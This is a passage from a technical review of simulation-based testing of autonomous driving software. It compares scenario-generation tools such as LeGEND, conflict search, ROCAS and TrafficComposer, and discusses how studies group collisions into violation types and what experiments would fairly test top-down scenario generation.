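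Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn to see which mattered. When they dropped conflict search and fed random scenarios straight into collision search, the number of violation types fell from 11 to 7. When they also replaced the targeted mutations with random ones, it fell to 4, slightly below AV-Fuzzer's 5. The number of collisions also fell, from 310 to 197 and then 123. The type exposure rate stayed between 3% and 4% in all three versions, although the full method found nearly three times as many types as the weakest one.

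The experiment didn't include conflict search with random mutations, so it doesn't show whether the first stage would be useful without the targeted changes. The averages suggest that this stage at least increases the number of conflicts, as it was designed to. The average per scenario rose from 3 to 12 over the full run, compared with a rise from 3 to 5 without the conflict stage.

### Conflict search against LeGEND

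For the comparison with LeGEND, Chen and colleagues opened up the whole San Francisco map. Their search placed the ego vehicle at a random location and surrounded it with three NPC vehicles that had random instructions. LeGEND started from accident reports as usual. Over 1,600 steps and three runs, the averages were:

| | Conflict search | LeGEND |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 178 | 110 |
| Collision types | 13 | 11 |
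| Steps to the first collision | 20 | 11 |
| Steps to the last new type | 1,333 | 1,356 |

LeGEND again found 11 violation types and produced about 6.9 collisions per 100 simulations, as it had in its developers' experiments. The larger budget brought more collisions but no more types, which suggests that the reports limited its variety more than the number of simulations did. Chen and colleagues note that LeGEND might do better with a larger or more varied set of reports, so they present their method as an alternative to LeGEND and don't claim that it is superior.

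LeGEND's faster start is due to one slow run of conflict search, which reached its first collision after 11, 12 and 36 steps. In the other two runs, conflict search was about as fast as LeGEND. It led more consistently in the number of violation types, finding 14, 12 and 14, all above LeGEND's average. On average, LeGEND found its last new type slightly later than conflict search did, although Chen and colleagues write that conflict search kept finding new types after LeGEND had levelled off. Their description may be true of the runs they plotted.

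In this experiment, conflict search, which has no functional level, had a wider search space than LeGEND. It could use the entire map, including intersections, and always had three NPC vehicles. LeGEND's code contains only two road set-ups, one straight and one curved, and the number of vehicles depends on the reports it uses. Chen and colleagues had catalogued 12 violation types on the straight road, and the full map added four more. If conflict search found at least two of those four in a typical run only because it had more roads and vehicles, that would account for its entire lead over LeGEND.

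The straight-road experiment avoids this problem. With one road and two NPC vehicles, conflict search averaged 11 types, as many as the same team counted for LeGEND with its curves included. This is a counterexample to the strong form of the claim, that a search without functional categories cannot match the variety of one that has them. The result applies only to LeGEND with its present reports, and it depends on sorting collisions by eye, so a difference of one or two types in either direction means little. On the full map, ranking by type exposure rate would put LeGEND ahead, with 10% against 7.3% for conflict search, even though LeGEND found fewer types and fewer collisions.

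The published averages also don't show how many violation types LeGEND and conflict search both found. This overlap matters to a tester who can run both methods, because two methods that each find 11 types are worth combining if the types differ. In the LeGEND experiment, AV-Fuzzer added no types, because LeGEND found every type that AV-Fuzzer found.

### The experiment that nobody has run

In each comparison, something other than the functional level also differed:

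| Comparison | Functional level | Search | Roads and NPC vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGEND and AV-Fuzzer | Only in LeGEND | Different | More roads for LeGEND |
| LeGEND and its one-model version | Same reports, different translation | Same | Set by the same reports |
| Conflict search and AV-Fuzzer | In neither | Different | Same |
| Conflict search and LeGEND | Only in LeGEND | Different | More roads and vehicles for conflict search |

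A team could isolate the effect of the functional level by running the same search on LeGEND's 20 logical scenarios and on a copy of each that keeps the road, number of NPC vehicles and search budget but leaves the manoeuvres open. If the originals produced more violation types, the manoeuvre descriptions would be responsible. Repeating the test with conflict search instead of LeGEND's genetic algorithm would show whether a better search makes the descriptions unnecessary or works well with them. Conflict search within LeGEND's logical scenarios might beat both existing methods, since its fitness functions don't require a random start.

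*Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) comes closest to keeping the search method constant. Its tool, TrafficComposer, builds scenarios from a written description and a picture of the traffic. Two existing fuzzers found 33 to 124% more bugs when they started from these scenarios. This is good evidence that scenarios built from descriptions make useful seeds. But a seed doesn't confine the search, because a fuzzer can mutate it until it no longer matches the description, and more bugs need not mean a wider variety of violations.

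Holding conditions equal is harder when one of the methods determines what a scenario contains. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) compares four search methods on the same maps, with 20 moving road users in every scenario. It also includes TARGET, a tool that derives its tests from traffic rules, but only in a separate comparison of how efficiently the tools find violations. The stated reason is that the main metrics don't suit TARGET's approach.

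Head-to-head experiments also face practical obstacles. Both LeGEND experiments used the LGSVL simulator, which its maker had already discontinued. Cheng, Briand and Zhou (2026) point out in *Drivora* that testing tools are hard to reuse because they often differ in their simulators, driving systems and scenario spaces. Their platform runs on CARLA and describes every scenario in the same low-level terms, such as the points along each vehicle's route. It includes 12 driving systems and five testing methods, and a systematic comparison is planned. A team could use such a platform to run a top-down and a bottom-up method with the same road and vehicles, without rewriting either method.

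Testing whether testers can control the diversity of violations through functional scenarios, rather than just how many types they find, would need another design, because Tang and colleagues never varied the set of reports. They could run LeGEND once with 20 reports of rear-end collisions and once with 20 reports of different kinds, using the same budget. If testers do have this control, the rear-end reports should produce few types of violation and the mixed reports many, and a tester should be able to predict most of those types from the reports before running any simulations.

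## How studies decide that two violations are different

The number of violation types a study counts depends on its rule for grouping collisions, and a different rule can change the count by a factor of ten or more. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving programs on a simulated two-lane highway with one other vehicle. For each program, the tool found about 200 failures, not counting near-duplicates, and automatic clustering grouped these into about 12 patterns. The researchers watched recordings from the clusters and found that the main patterns were either unsafe sideways moves or failures to slow down, so the same failures could also be counted as two types.

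The rule for telling violations apart can also affect which method looks better. Dynasto uses a genetic algorithm to vary the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, and the team compared it with a version that picks them at random. On one of the two programs, the genetic algorithm led to 31% more failures, but the number of patterns did not differ significantly.

The simplest rule groups violations by the requirement that the ego vehicle broke. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) started from 1,000 runs of DriveFuzz, an existing testing tool, on the driving system Autoware. The ego vehicle broke at least one requirement in 169 of them. It ran a red light in 150 runs, left its lane in 76, collided in 23 and got stuck in 10, and many runs included more than one of these violations. This rule can't produce more than four types, and red-light violations occurred in nearly nine in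 ten failing runs. Most researchers therefore use finer rules, which compare the manoeuvres before the crash, the parameters of the scenario, the recorded movements or the cause in the software.

### Manoeuvres before the crash

Dynasto automates a rule like the one behind the type counts for LeGEND and conflict search. At each time step it records a code, such as 6 when the other vehicle cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle, 7 when it slows down in the ego vehicle's lane, 999 for a collision and 0 when nothing notable happens. In an example that Humeniuk and colleagues give, the other vehicle cuts in, then slows down, and the ego vehicle hits it:

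[0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999]

Dynasto compares two such sequences by their Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If the cut-in happens two steps earlier, the sequence becomes [0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999], which is at a distance of 2 from the original. If the other vehicle was always in front and never cut in, the sequence is [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999], at a distance of 1. The crash without a cut-in therefore counts as more similar to the original than the cut-in crash with slightly different timing, although most people would group the two cut-in crashes together.

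Dynasto turns distances into groups by linking each crash to its nearest neighbours and finding densely connected parts of the resulting network. The team tuned this procedure until it matched how people had sorted about 100 crashes into seven groups. The software applies the rule consistently, but human judgement determined how fine the groups are.

### Distance between parameters

A tester can apply a distance rule without watching the run, because it compares only the numbers that define each scenario. In the cut-in box, take one scenario with the ego vehicle at 15 m/s, the NPC vehicle at 10 m/s and a gap of 12 metres, and another with 19 m/s, 14 m/s and the same gap. In both, the ego vehicle closes a 12-metre gap at 5 m/s, so the start of the conflict looks the same from inside the ego vehicle. With each parameter scaled to its range, however, the distance between the scenarios is

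√(0.4² + 0.4² + 0²) ≈ 0.57,

about a third of the largest distance possible in the box. If the ego vehicle crashed in both, a rule with a threshold of 0.5 would count two types.

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, used a related rule that shows how loosely a plan can correspond to the crash it causes. In their tool, one language model writes scenarios and a more capable one advises it when the search stalls. Each scenario has six entries for each of two NPC vehicles, one for every ten seconds, and each entry sets a target speed and a position around the ego vehicle. The scenario's "fingerprint" consists of all twelve entries, with speeds rounded down to multiples of 10 mph. Collisions with different fingerprints count as different "failure clusters", even if only one entry differs.

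Eight positions and seven speed steps give 56¹², or roughly 10²¹, possible fingerprints, so an exact match is unlikely unless a search deliberately reuses its plans. Teach-to-Crash caused about 408 collisions per run, which fell into about 404 clusters, so nearly every collision was its own type. The average collision came after only 18 seconds, when each NPC vehicle was still on the second of its six entries. Since a collision ends the run, two plans that differed only in later entries would produce the same crash but count as two clusters.

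Ghazal and colleagues compared their tool with ChatScene, which uses language models to turn written descriptions into executable scenarios. ChatScene's collisions fell into only 199 clusters in one set-up and 289 in the other, which Ghazal and colleagues attribute to its varied wording often compiling to similar behaviour. This is plausible, since LeGEND's small vocabulary can have the same effect, but the cluster counts aren't evidence for it. They are low because ChatScene caused fewer collisions, about 201 and 290 per run, and around 99% of those also had their own fingerprint. By the same calculation, only about 65% of the collisions found by PAFOT, a genetic search, had their own fingerprint. PAFOT therefore repeated its plans more often, but fingerprints can't show how often it repeated the same kind of crash.

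### Clusters of recorded movements

Recordings show what the ego vehicle did, so a rule that uses them can separate crashes that began in the same way. Software reduces each recording to a few numbers and groups the recordings whose numbers are close. Researchers then usually report two measures. Coverage is the share of all known clusters that a method reached. Entropy measures how evenly its failures are spread over clusters:

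H = −Σ p_i ln(p_i) / ln(k),

where p_i is the share of failures in cluster i and k is the number of clusters. It is 100% when every cluster has the same number of failures and approaches zero when nearly all the failures are in one.

These measures can rank two methods in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten known clusters, each method finds 100 failures, and k counts only the clusters that the method reached:

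| Failures in each cluster | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in each of two clusters | 20% | 100% |
| 91 in one cluster, 1 in each of the other nine | 100% | 22% |

An engineer who wants to know all the ways the software can fail would prefer the second result, despite its low entropy.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) shows this conflict in its results. Its tool decides for each scenario whether a fast, simple simulator is enough or a slower, more realistic one is necessary. When a pedestrian crossed the road in front of the ego vehicle, the tool reached 94% of the clusters with an entropy of 43%. A rival method, which predicts some results without simulating them, reached 11% of the clusters with an entropy of 91%. Entropy can be that high with so few clusters only if its scale ignores the clusters a method missed, so entropy alone would have made the narrower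 search look better.

In the cut-in experiment, all the scenarios belonged to one functional category, in which a slower vehicle moves into the ego vehicle's lane, but the failures formed several clusters. SimFusion reached all of the clusters, a search that used only the realistic simulator reached 83%, and the method that predicts results reached 17%. A tester who moved on after the first cut-in crash would have missed most of the clusters. Some clusters may differ less than they seem to, because the clustering features include the ego vehicle's speed and its closest distance to the other vehicle. One kind of crash at two speeds could therefore form two clusters.

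The clustering also removes rare types. Sorokin and colleagues set a minimum cluster size of three failures for one driving system and six for the other, so a type that occurred twice would never appear in the count. This makes the Chao1 estimate unusable, because it relies on types that occurred once or twice. Coverage is also limited because the list of known clusters comes from the failures of the methods under comparison, so a type that none of them found doesn't lower any method's score.

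Varied scenarios don't necessarily lead to varied failures. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) tested a program that steers a car along generated tracks. They compared two searches for failures: an older one that rewards only likely failure, and a new one that also rewards variety among the tracks. The failing tracks were no more varied with the new search (median entropy of 57%, against 62%), but the paths the car took when it failed were much more varied (72%, against 34%). The median number of failure types also rose from 3 to 5.5, though with large differences between runs. In a parking task, the new search increased the variety of both the starting situations and the failures. A functional scenario controls the starting situation, so these results support measuring the variety of failures separately.

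### Causes in the software

The fourth rule groups violations by what an engineer would have to repair. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automated part of this work. In one case, a research driving system called LAV stopped without warning in a roundabout. ROCAS replayed the accident in a simulator, looked for the smallest change to the surroundings that would prevent it, and found that removing a red truck was enough. It then compared the messages between the software's modules with and without the accident to find the module whose behaviour changed first. Finally, it searched that module's settings for a change that would also prevent the stop.

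That setting was a braking threshold. LAV brakes when a neural network's estimate of the probability that it should brake exceeds 0.1, and the truck looked enough like a red traffic light to raise the estimate to about 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the car drove on. Raising the maximum speed made no difference. ROCAS also requires the ego vehicle's path before the accident to stay almost the same, because otherwise it could prevent every crash by keeping the car parked.

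Such analysis is rare. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada et al., 2026) screened 2,000 search results and found only 15 papers on debugging, one of them about ROCAS. The study notes that each module runs hundreds or thousands of times in a single scenario, and that its output changes what the sensors pick up next. A small steering error can therefore look like a perception error a second later.

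Cao and colleagues show how much grouping violations by outcome can miss. They took 30 of their failing runs and had language models vary them while trying to keep the original cause. Of the 180 variants, 94 led to some violation, but reviewers could confirm the original mechanism in only 65 and found partial evidence for it in another 34. These figures are uncertain because two doctoral students handled the evidence and the reviews, and Cao and colleagues don't report how often the students agreed.

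### Three crashes and two faults

A small example shows how the four rules can disagree. Suppose a driving system has two faults. It detects dark cars 1.2 seconds late, and in rain it never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s². A tester records three crashes, each with the ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s:

- On a dry road, a dark car cuts in 15 metres ahead at 10 m/s. When the software detects it, the gap is only 3 metres, and avoiding the crash would take 16.7 m/s².
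- In rain, a white car cuts in at the same speed and distance. The software reacts at once but brakes too gently, and the ego vehicle is still 5 m/s faster than the white car when it hits it.
- In rain, a stationary truck comes into view 60 metres ahead. The software again reacts at once and brakes too gently, and the ego vehicle hits the truck at 10 m/s.

Without the faults, braking at 3.3 m/s² would have been enough in all three cases. The rules would group the crashes as follows:

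| Grouping rule | The two cut-in crashes | The two crashes in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvres | Same type | Different types |
| Parameter distance | Same type, unless colour and weather are parameters | Different types |
| Recorded movements | Probably different types | Depends on the features |
| Cause | Different types | Same type |

Grouping by manoeuvre puts the cut-in crashes into one type even though two different faults caused them, and it splits the crashes in rain into two types even though they share a fault. The number of types matches the number of faults, two of each, only by coincidence. An engineer who watches one recording of each type might pick the ones with the white car and the truck, fix the braking and never learn that the software detects dark cars late.

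Feng and colleagues' data contain similar cases. They sorted 144 known accidents into 12 types and traced ten of these to a setting. Four of the ten were collisions between Apollo and another vehicle at an intersection, and each had a different cause:

| What happened | Setting that ROCAS changed | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo took a slow car for a stationary object | Speed below which an obstacle counts as still | 0.99 | 0.50 |
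| Apollo tried to overtake an oncoming truck while turning left | Minimum distance for overtaking | 10 | 40 |
| Apollo wavered between overtaking and yielding | Time buffer for overtaking | 3 | 2 |
| A truck skidded on wet ground | Safety buffer | 0.1 | 1.0 |

These four types account for 78 of the 144 accidents. A rule based only on the outcome and the kind of road would merge all four into one type.

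ROCAS traced two other types of violation to the same setting, LAV's braking threshold. In one, LAV stopped suddenly for the red truck, and the threshold had to rise from 0.1 to 0.2. In the other, LAV stopped suddenly for a traffic light that it saw from the wrong direction, and the threshold had to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The truck slightly misled the network, whereas the traffic light was real and the network recognized it, but it didn't apply to the car. The two types may therefore have different faults, so even a cause-based rule needs a definition of "the same cause".

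The ten types led to nine different settings, but this is weak evidence that types are a good guide to causes, because some type descriptions already contain the cause. For example, an outside observer could not tell that Apollo "took a slow car for a stationary object". The remaining two types had no setting to change because the software lacked a feature, such as a way to avoid being hit by vehicles from the side or from behind.

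### How the top-down claim becomes circular

The argument for top-down generation assumes that violations in different functional categories are of different types. When researchers define both categories and types by manoeuvres, this is true almost by definition. A crash after a cut-in and a crash after the car in front brakes fall into different categories and therefore count as different types, regardless of what went wrong in the software. Spreading the tests over more categories then increases the number of types, as long as each category produces a crash.

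Suppose a driving system's only fault is that it never brakes. A tester who runs one test in each of twenty scenario categories could record twenty types of violation, while a tester who runs twenty cut-ins would record one. The first result looks twenty times as diverse, but both testers have found the same fault, and one repair would prevent all forty crashes.

The circularity is only partial, because the software still has to fail in each category and the ego vehicle's behaviour can split one category into several types. Dynasto's codes include three manoeuvres by the ego vehicle, and several of the main patterns began when the ego vehicle changed lanes without enough room. A tester who scripts only the NPC vehicles can't choose those patterns in advance. Rules that depend more on the ego vehicle's actions therefore have less built-in bias towards top-down generation.

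Defining violation types by manoeuvre most affects the comparison between LeGEND and its simplified version. The simplified version lost manoeuvres in translation, and a method that does so will usually find fewer types under this rule. The fall from 11 types to two is therefore good evidence that LeGEND's full translation preserves situations, but much weaker evidence that it reveals more faults. Chen and colleagues' result becomes somewhat more impressive, because the rule, if anything, favoured LeGEND.

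The circularity does no harm for some purposes. An authority may want to know how many kinds of traffic situation a vehicle crashes in, because a crash endangers passengers and pedestrians whatever fault caused it. Counting violations by manoeuvre type gives that number directly, but it can't show whether functional scenarios also help developers find more kinds of defect.

### Measures that would test the claim fairly

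A fair test needs a grouping rule that doesn't reuse the features that define the categories. Researchers should also fix the rule before they know which method produced which crash. The easiest option is to cluster crashes by the ego vehicle's response alone, such as when it started to brake, how hard it braked, whether it steered and how fast it was going at impact. Simulators already record these quantities, so the main extra work is sorting a set of crashes by hand for calibration, about 100 in Dynasto's case. Researchers could then count the clusters in equal numbers of crashes from each method and repeat the count with finer and coarser clusters. If a method leads at only one level of detail, its lead may come from the grouping rule. This would reduce the circularity but still wouldn't count faults, because one fault can produce several responses.

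Grouping crashes by repair comes closer. Two crashes belong together if the same small change to the software prevents both. A team could use ROCAS to find such a change for one crash and then rerun all the others with it. At half a minute per simulation, rerunning 200 crashes takes 100 minutes, or about 20 hours for twelve different changes. Finding the changes is the slow part. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and when Feng and colleagues searched those of all modules, they found no answer within 12 hours. ROCAS makes the search feasible by limiting it to one module, but an engineer still has to work out why the setting mattered. The method also can't identify a faulty setting in end-to-end driving systems, which replace the separate modules with one large neural network.

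Planting defects avoids most of that work. Researchers could add twenty known defects to a driving system, give each method the same test budget and count how many defects each method reveals. To find which defect caused a crash, they would remove the defects one at a time and rerun the scenario each time. For 100 crashes, this would take up to 2,000 simulations, or about 17 hours, in addition to the original search. Some crashes would need two defects at once, and others would happen without any planted defect. The choice of defects matters even more, because planting one for each manoeuvre in the catalogue would bring the circularity back. Somebody who hasn't seen the catalogue should therefore choose them.

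## Categories from rules, combinations and crash records

LeGEND takes its functional scenarios from accident reports, but testers can also derive them from combinations of road features and manoeuvres, traffic law, formal specifications, or the crash records of driverless cars. Teams have built tools for each of these sources, and most of the tools produce the situations the tester asked for. Very few teams have checked whether the resulting violations are more varied than those a search without categories would find on the same budget, so there is little evidence outside LeGEND that functional scenarios make violations more diverse.

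### Combinations of features

*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) generates categories mechanically from a tester's list of features, the values each can take and the combinations that cannot occur. Its small example has three kinds of weather (sunny, rainy, cloudy), two roads (straight, T-junction) and three actions by the ego vehicle (drive straight, turn left, make a U-turn). Left turns on a straight road are impossible, which leaves 15 of the 18 combinations.

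Every added feature multiplies the number of combinations, so ComOpT uses k-way combinatorial testing. This requires only that each possible combination of values of any k features occurs in at least one test. For k = 2, the example has 6 pairs of weather and road, 9 of weather and action, and 5 of road and action, or 20 in total. One test covers three pairs, and an optimizer keeps choosing the scenario that adds the most new ones. Nine scenarios are enough, with the road in each cell:

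| | Drive straight | Turn left | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Straight road | T-junction | T-junction |
| Rainy | T-junction | T-junction | Straight road |
| Cloudy | Straight road | T-junction | T-junction |

At least nine tests are needed, because weather and action alone form nine pairs and each test contains only one of them. Covering pairs instead of all combinations saves few tests here, but the saving grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, yet six tests can cover every pair. Covering every pair can still miss a failure that needs three features at once. For example, all nine tests miss a failure that occurs only when the ego vehicle makes a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain.

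ComOpT then looks for a place on the map that fits each abstract scenario. For a T-junction, it needs three roads that meet at angles of about 180, 90 and 90 degrees. It draws the remaining values at random and runs the simulation. If nothing goes wrong, it adds a vehicle timed to meet the ego vehicle at a vulnerable moment. For example, if the ego vehicle changes lanes after 8 seconds and the new vehicle drives at 10 m/s, ComOpT starts the new vehicle about 80 metres from the meeting point. It adjusts this distance after each run. If the ego vehicle reacts with a new sequence of manoeuvres, ComOpT explores that sequence too. This second stage is a bottom-up search within each category.

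The ComOpT team tested Apollo with three concrete versions of each of 15 abstract scenarios. Five of these 45 runs ended in a collision or came very close to one. In a second stage, which added a vehicle, 130 of the 273 variations did the same. ComOpT won a testing competition against more than 110 other teams. Nobody ran the second stage on 45 randomly chosen scenarios for comparison, so these results don't show whether the pairwise categories contributed anything.

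All the collisions between vehicles were rear-end or sideways. Li, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the map, which has no roads where Apollo may overtake in the opposite lane, so head-on crashes could happen only if another vehicle broke the law. A finer grouping rule would have given more types of collision, but varying the weather and the road cannot add a type that the map and the scripted traffic exclude. Some of the most useful discoveries were driving errors rather than collisions. Apollo failed to make simple right turns because it didn't change lanes first, and it ran red lights when it still had room to stop.

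### Traffic rules

Traffic law is an attractive source of scenario categories because it is already written and driverless cars have to obey it. *TARGET* (2023) uses a language model to translate a traffic rule into a structured functional scenario. A program then finds a suitable place on the map and completes a script, which the simulator runs while a monitor logs errors. In a later account of *TARGET*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) report 284 scenarios from 54 rules. Across seven driving systems, these led to 610 violations, collisions and timeouts, and developers confirmed two of them as genuine issues.

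This shows that testers can get failing tests from a rule book, but not that the rules made the failures more numerous or more varied. Showing that would require comparing the 610 incidents with those from 284 scenarios from another source. The gap between 610 incidents and two confirmed issues also shows that a count of violations is a poor measure of faults, although developers may not have examined the other incidents.

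The size of a rule catalogue depends partly on how its makers divide the rules. According to *Testing Automated Driving Systems by Breaking Many Laws Efficiently* (2023), 13 testable articles of Chinese traffic law contain 81 violation situations, while 16 articles of Singapore's law contain 43. If a tester runs a fixed number of tests for each situation instead of for each article, a Chinese article gets about six times as many tests on average.

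Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, provide a comparison with other methods. Their tool, SLaFE, uses language models to work out where and under what conditions the ego vehicle would break a rule. For the rule about yielding to pedestrians, the place is the crosswalk and the condition is that somebody is on it. A search then looks for scenarios with a high value of

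score = reachable area inside the forbidden region / total reachable area.

If the ego vehicle can reach 200 m² of road and 30 m² of that is crosswalk, the score is 30/200, or 0.15. Adding a vehicle that blocks 80 m² of the permitted road raises the score to 30/120, or 0.25. The search steers the ego vehicle towards a violation by removing its alternatives.

Liu and colleagues chose ten rules and gave every method three hours of computing time and ten starting scenarios that matched the rules. SLaFE made Apollo break all ten rules. VioHawk, which also steers the ego vehicle towards regions where it would break a rule, made it break nine. Two other law-based tools, ABLE and LawBreaker, made it break three and two. Among the general fuzzers, AutoFuzz made it break one, and AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz found no violations of the ten rules.

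AV-Fuzzer started from scenarios that matched the rules but still triggered no violations of them. Its fitness function rewards closeness to a collision, which does little to make a car park too near a stop sign. Starting in the right category is therefore not enough if the search then optimizes for something else. We can learn little about categories from the difference between SLaFE and VioHawk, since both methods have them.

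The ten rules are both the categories and the violation types, so this experiment is the clearest case of the circularity problem. Four of the rules forbid parking on or near a crosswalk, near a traffic light or near a stop sign. If Apollo ignores these features when it chooses where to stop, one fault could account for four of the ten violation types.

SLaFE also gains from weakening the boundaries between categories, although strict boundaries give a tester control over the budget. It groups similar rules and shares promising scenarios among them. Without this sharing, it triggered nine violations instead of ten and needed 11.7 simulations per rule instead of 5.5. The rule it missed forbids driving over a crosswalk when another vehicle has stopped behind it. The separate search for that rule never produced the necessary traffic, but scenarios evolved for traffic-light rules already contained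 it.

### Formal specifications

A written rule is often vague about when it applies. A formal specification removes that ambiguity, and software can then list every way the rule's conditions can be met. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rule's precondition, expressed in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "A now and B eventually". If the precondition is "A or B", STADA splits it into three cases: only A, only B, and both.

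One of their rules applies when the ego vehicle begins to follow another vehicle too closely. Before that moment, at least one of three statements must be false: the two vehicles are too close, they are in the same lane, and the ego vehicle is behind. Of the 2³ − 1 = 7 ways this can happen, four are physically possible. Each of those four becomes a category without anyone having to think of it.

Saha and colleagues gave each method a budget of 80 simulations. STADA reached 12 of the 15 feasible categories with both of the driving systems they tested. Random traffic reached two or three, and random traffic with ten times as many vehicles reached five. STADA passed five within about a dozen simulations. The comparison is properly controlled and shows that targeted generation covers the categories much faster than chance. But random traffic is a weak baseline because it doesn't learn from earlier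 runs. The study also counted the situations that the ego vehicle got into, not the rules it then broke.

The methods' failures show a limit on the tester's control. One category requires the ego vehicle to overtake using the opposite lane. STADA planned suitable routes, but both driving systems stayed behind the slower vehicle. A tester can include this category in the catalogue and run the simulations without ever testing it, because it occurs only if the driving system under test overtakes. A second category required two vehicles to arrive at an intersection within the same twentieth of a second. No method achieved this, but STADA succeeded after the team relaxed the wording to "eventually".

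Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, address the risk that a scenario no longer fits its category once it is simulated. Their tool, RoadLogic, plans the manoeuvres from a formal description, simulates them and checks the recording against the description. If the two don't match, it discards the recording and plans again. LeGEND doesn't check the finished run in this way.

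All 70 simulations, ten for each of seven descriptions, matched their descriptions. They were also very similar to one another, because the planner usually made a new plan by changing the last step of the previous one. Bartocci and colleagues measured similarity as the number of road cells that vehicles occupied in both runs, divided by the number they occupied in either. If two runs use 100 cells each and share 80, the similarity is 80/120, or about 0.67. Choosing starting distances and other values at random made the runs much more varied, but some then failed to match their description and others ran out of time. A tester may therefore have to give up some reliability to get variety, even within one category. The experiment measured how varied the traffic was but did not measure the variety of crashes.

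### Descriptions as starting points for a fuzzer

Top-down and bottom-up generation can also work in sequence, with a description supplying the first scenario and a fuzzer then changing it freely. *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* has the most careful experiments on this. Without any fuzzing, 37 of the 120 scenarios that its tool, TrafficComposer, built from descriptions and pictures caused at least one of six driving systems to crash or break a rule. Apollo failed in 7 scenarios and the simplest system in 27.

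The team then gave two fuzzers equal numbers of starting scenarios from three sources and ran each combination for six hours, ten times over. The average numbers of failures were:

| Driving system | Fuzzer's own scenarios | TARGET | TrafficComposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 22.1 | 21.8 | 39.1 |
| Autoware | 19.2 | 20.9 | 41.6 |
| MMFN | 22.6 | 25.2 | 43.8 |
| TransFuser | 20.9 | 20.1 | 45.1 |
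| Roach | 23.7 | 28.3 | 48.3 |
| Behavior Agent | 36.0 | 41.6 | 55.2 |

Fuzzers found 53 to 117% more failures when they started from TrafficComposer's scenarios than when they started from their own. TARGET's scenarios, which were derived from traffic law, gave no consistent advantage. This comparison provides the control that TARGET's total of 610 lacks, and it suggests that a catalogue of rules doesn't by itself make a good starting point.

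Much of TrafficComposer's lead may come from busier traffic. Its scenarios contain almost eight other road users on average, whereas TARGET's contain one. The original scenarios of DriveFuzz, the fuzzer used for five of the six systems, also contain one. For the sixth system, Apollo, the fuzzer was LawBreaker, whose developers had written its original scenarios by hand, with seven other road users on average. TrafficComposer's scenarios still led to 77% more failures than those did, so something besides the number of road users must have helped with Apollo.

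The team also translated the same descriptions with both tools. TARGET's method got 74.3% of the details right and TrafficComposer 97.0%, and the more accurate scenarios led to 17% to 109% more failures. (The team reports 33% as the lower end, but its figures for Roach give 17%.) This agrees with the finding that LeGEND loses most of its violation types when its translation gets worse. However, TARGET cannot read the pictures, so its versions probably also left out vehicles. The increases are also in the number of failures, not the number of violation types.

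### Asking for a particular kind of crash

The most direct test of control is to request one type of collision and see whether it happens. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2025) does this with five types from US crash statistics. Its model receives a few seconds of recorded traffic, the requested type and the time until impact. It first predicts the "collision pattern", which is the vehicle that will hit the ego vehicle and how the two will be positioned at impact. It then calculates a smooth path that brings the attacking vehicle to that position on time.

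They measured how often a collision occurred and how often it was of the requested type. Multiplying the two gives the share of requests that succeeded:

| Requested type | Collision occurred | Type was right | Request succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 73% | 62% | 45% |
| Opposite direction | 77% | 90% | 69% |
| Rear-end | 84% | 87% | 73% |
| Crossing at a junction | 81% | 84% | 68% |
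| Left turn across the ego vehicle's path | 90% | 76% | 68% |

About two thirds of all requests succeeded, compared with about 17% for the best of three alternative models, which received the same requests but did not predict the pattern first. The true rate may be slightly lower for the last two types, because the vehicles meet at about 90 degrees in both and the check measures only this angle, so one type would pass as the other.

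These results describe an ego vehicle that follows its recorded path and cannot react. Chen, Kung and colleagues also ran the scenarios against three planning programs that can react. The average collision rate fell to between 29 and 39%, depending on the planner. The rate was as low as 6% for left turns across the path with one planner, and as high as 76% for rear-end collisions with another. The paper doesn't report whether the remaining collisions were still of the requested type. A tester can therefore arrange the traffic for a chosen crash quite reliably, but whether the crash happens depends on the driving software. If the software avoids every left-turn collision, the tester is reassured about left turns but has not added to the variety of violations.

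### Crash records of driverless cars

The reports LeGEND uses describe crashes that human drivers had between 2005 and 2007. They are a reasonable guide to dangerous traffic but a poor guide to software errors, such as Apollo mistaking two cars side by side for one. Records of automated-vehicle crashes, which companies now have to file with NHTSA, should be a better guide to these errors. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) turns these records into a catalogue.

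Parashar and Fan began with 2,295 crashes, of which 1,911 had a readable description. They then kept only the 235 crashes in which each vehicle was driving straight, turning left or turning right, because their simulator can easily reproduce these movements. Their categories combine the two vehicles' movements with the type of road and the presence or absence of a work zone. They count 25 permissible categories, of which 14 occur in the records. One of them, two vehicles driving straight at an intersection without a work zone, accounts for 104 of the 235 crashes.

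To limit the test suite to 20 scenarios, the researchers sorted the crashes into 20 clusters and had a language model write one scenario for each. Where a record contained no useful details, the model made up a plausible crash. Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched their categories completely. Two had the other vehicle moving in the wrong direction, and one included an unrequested work zone.

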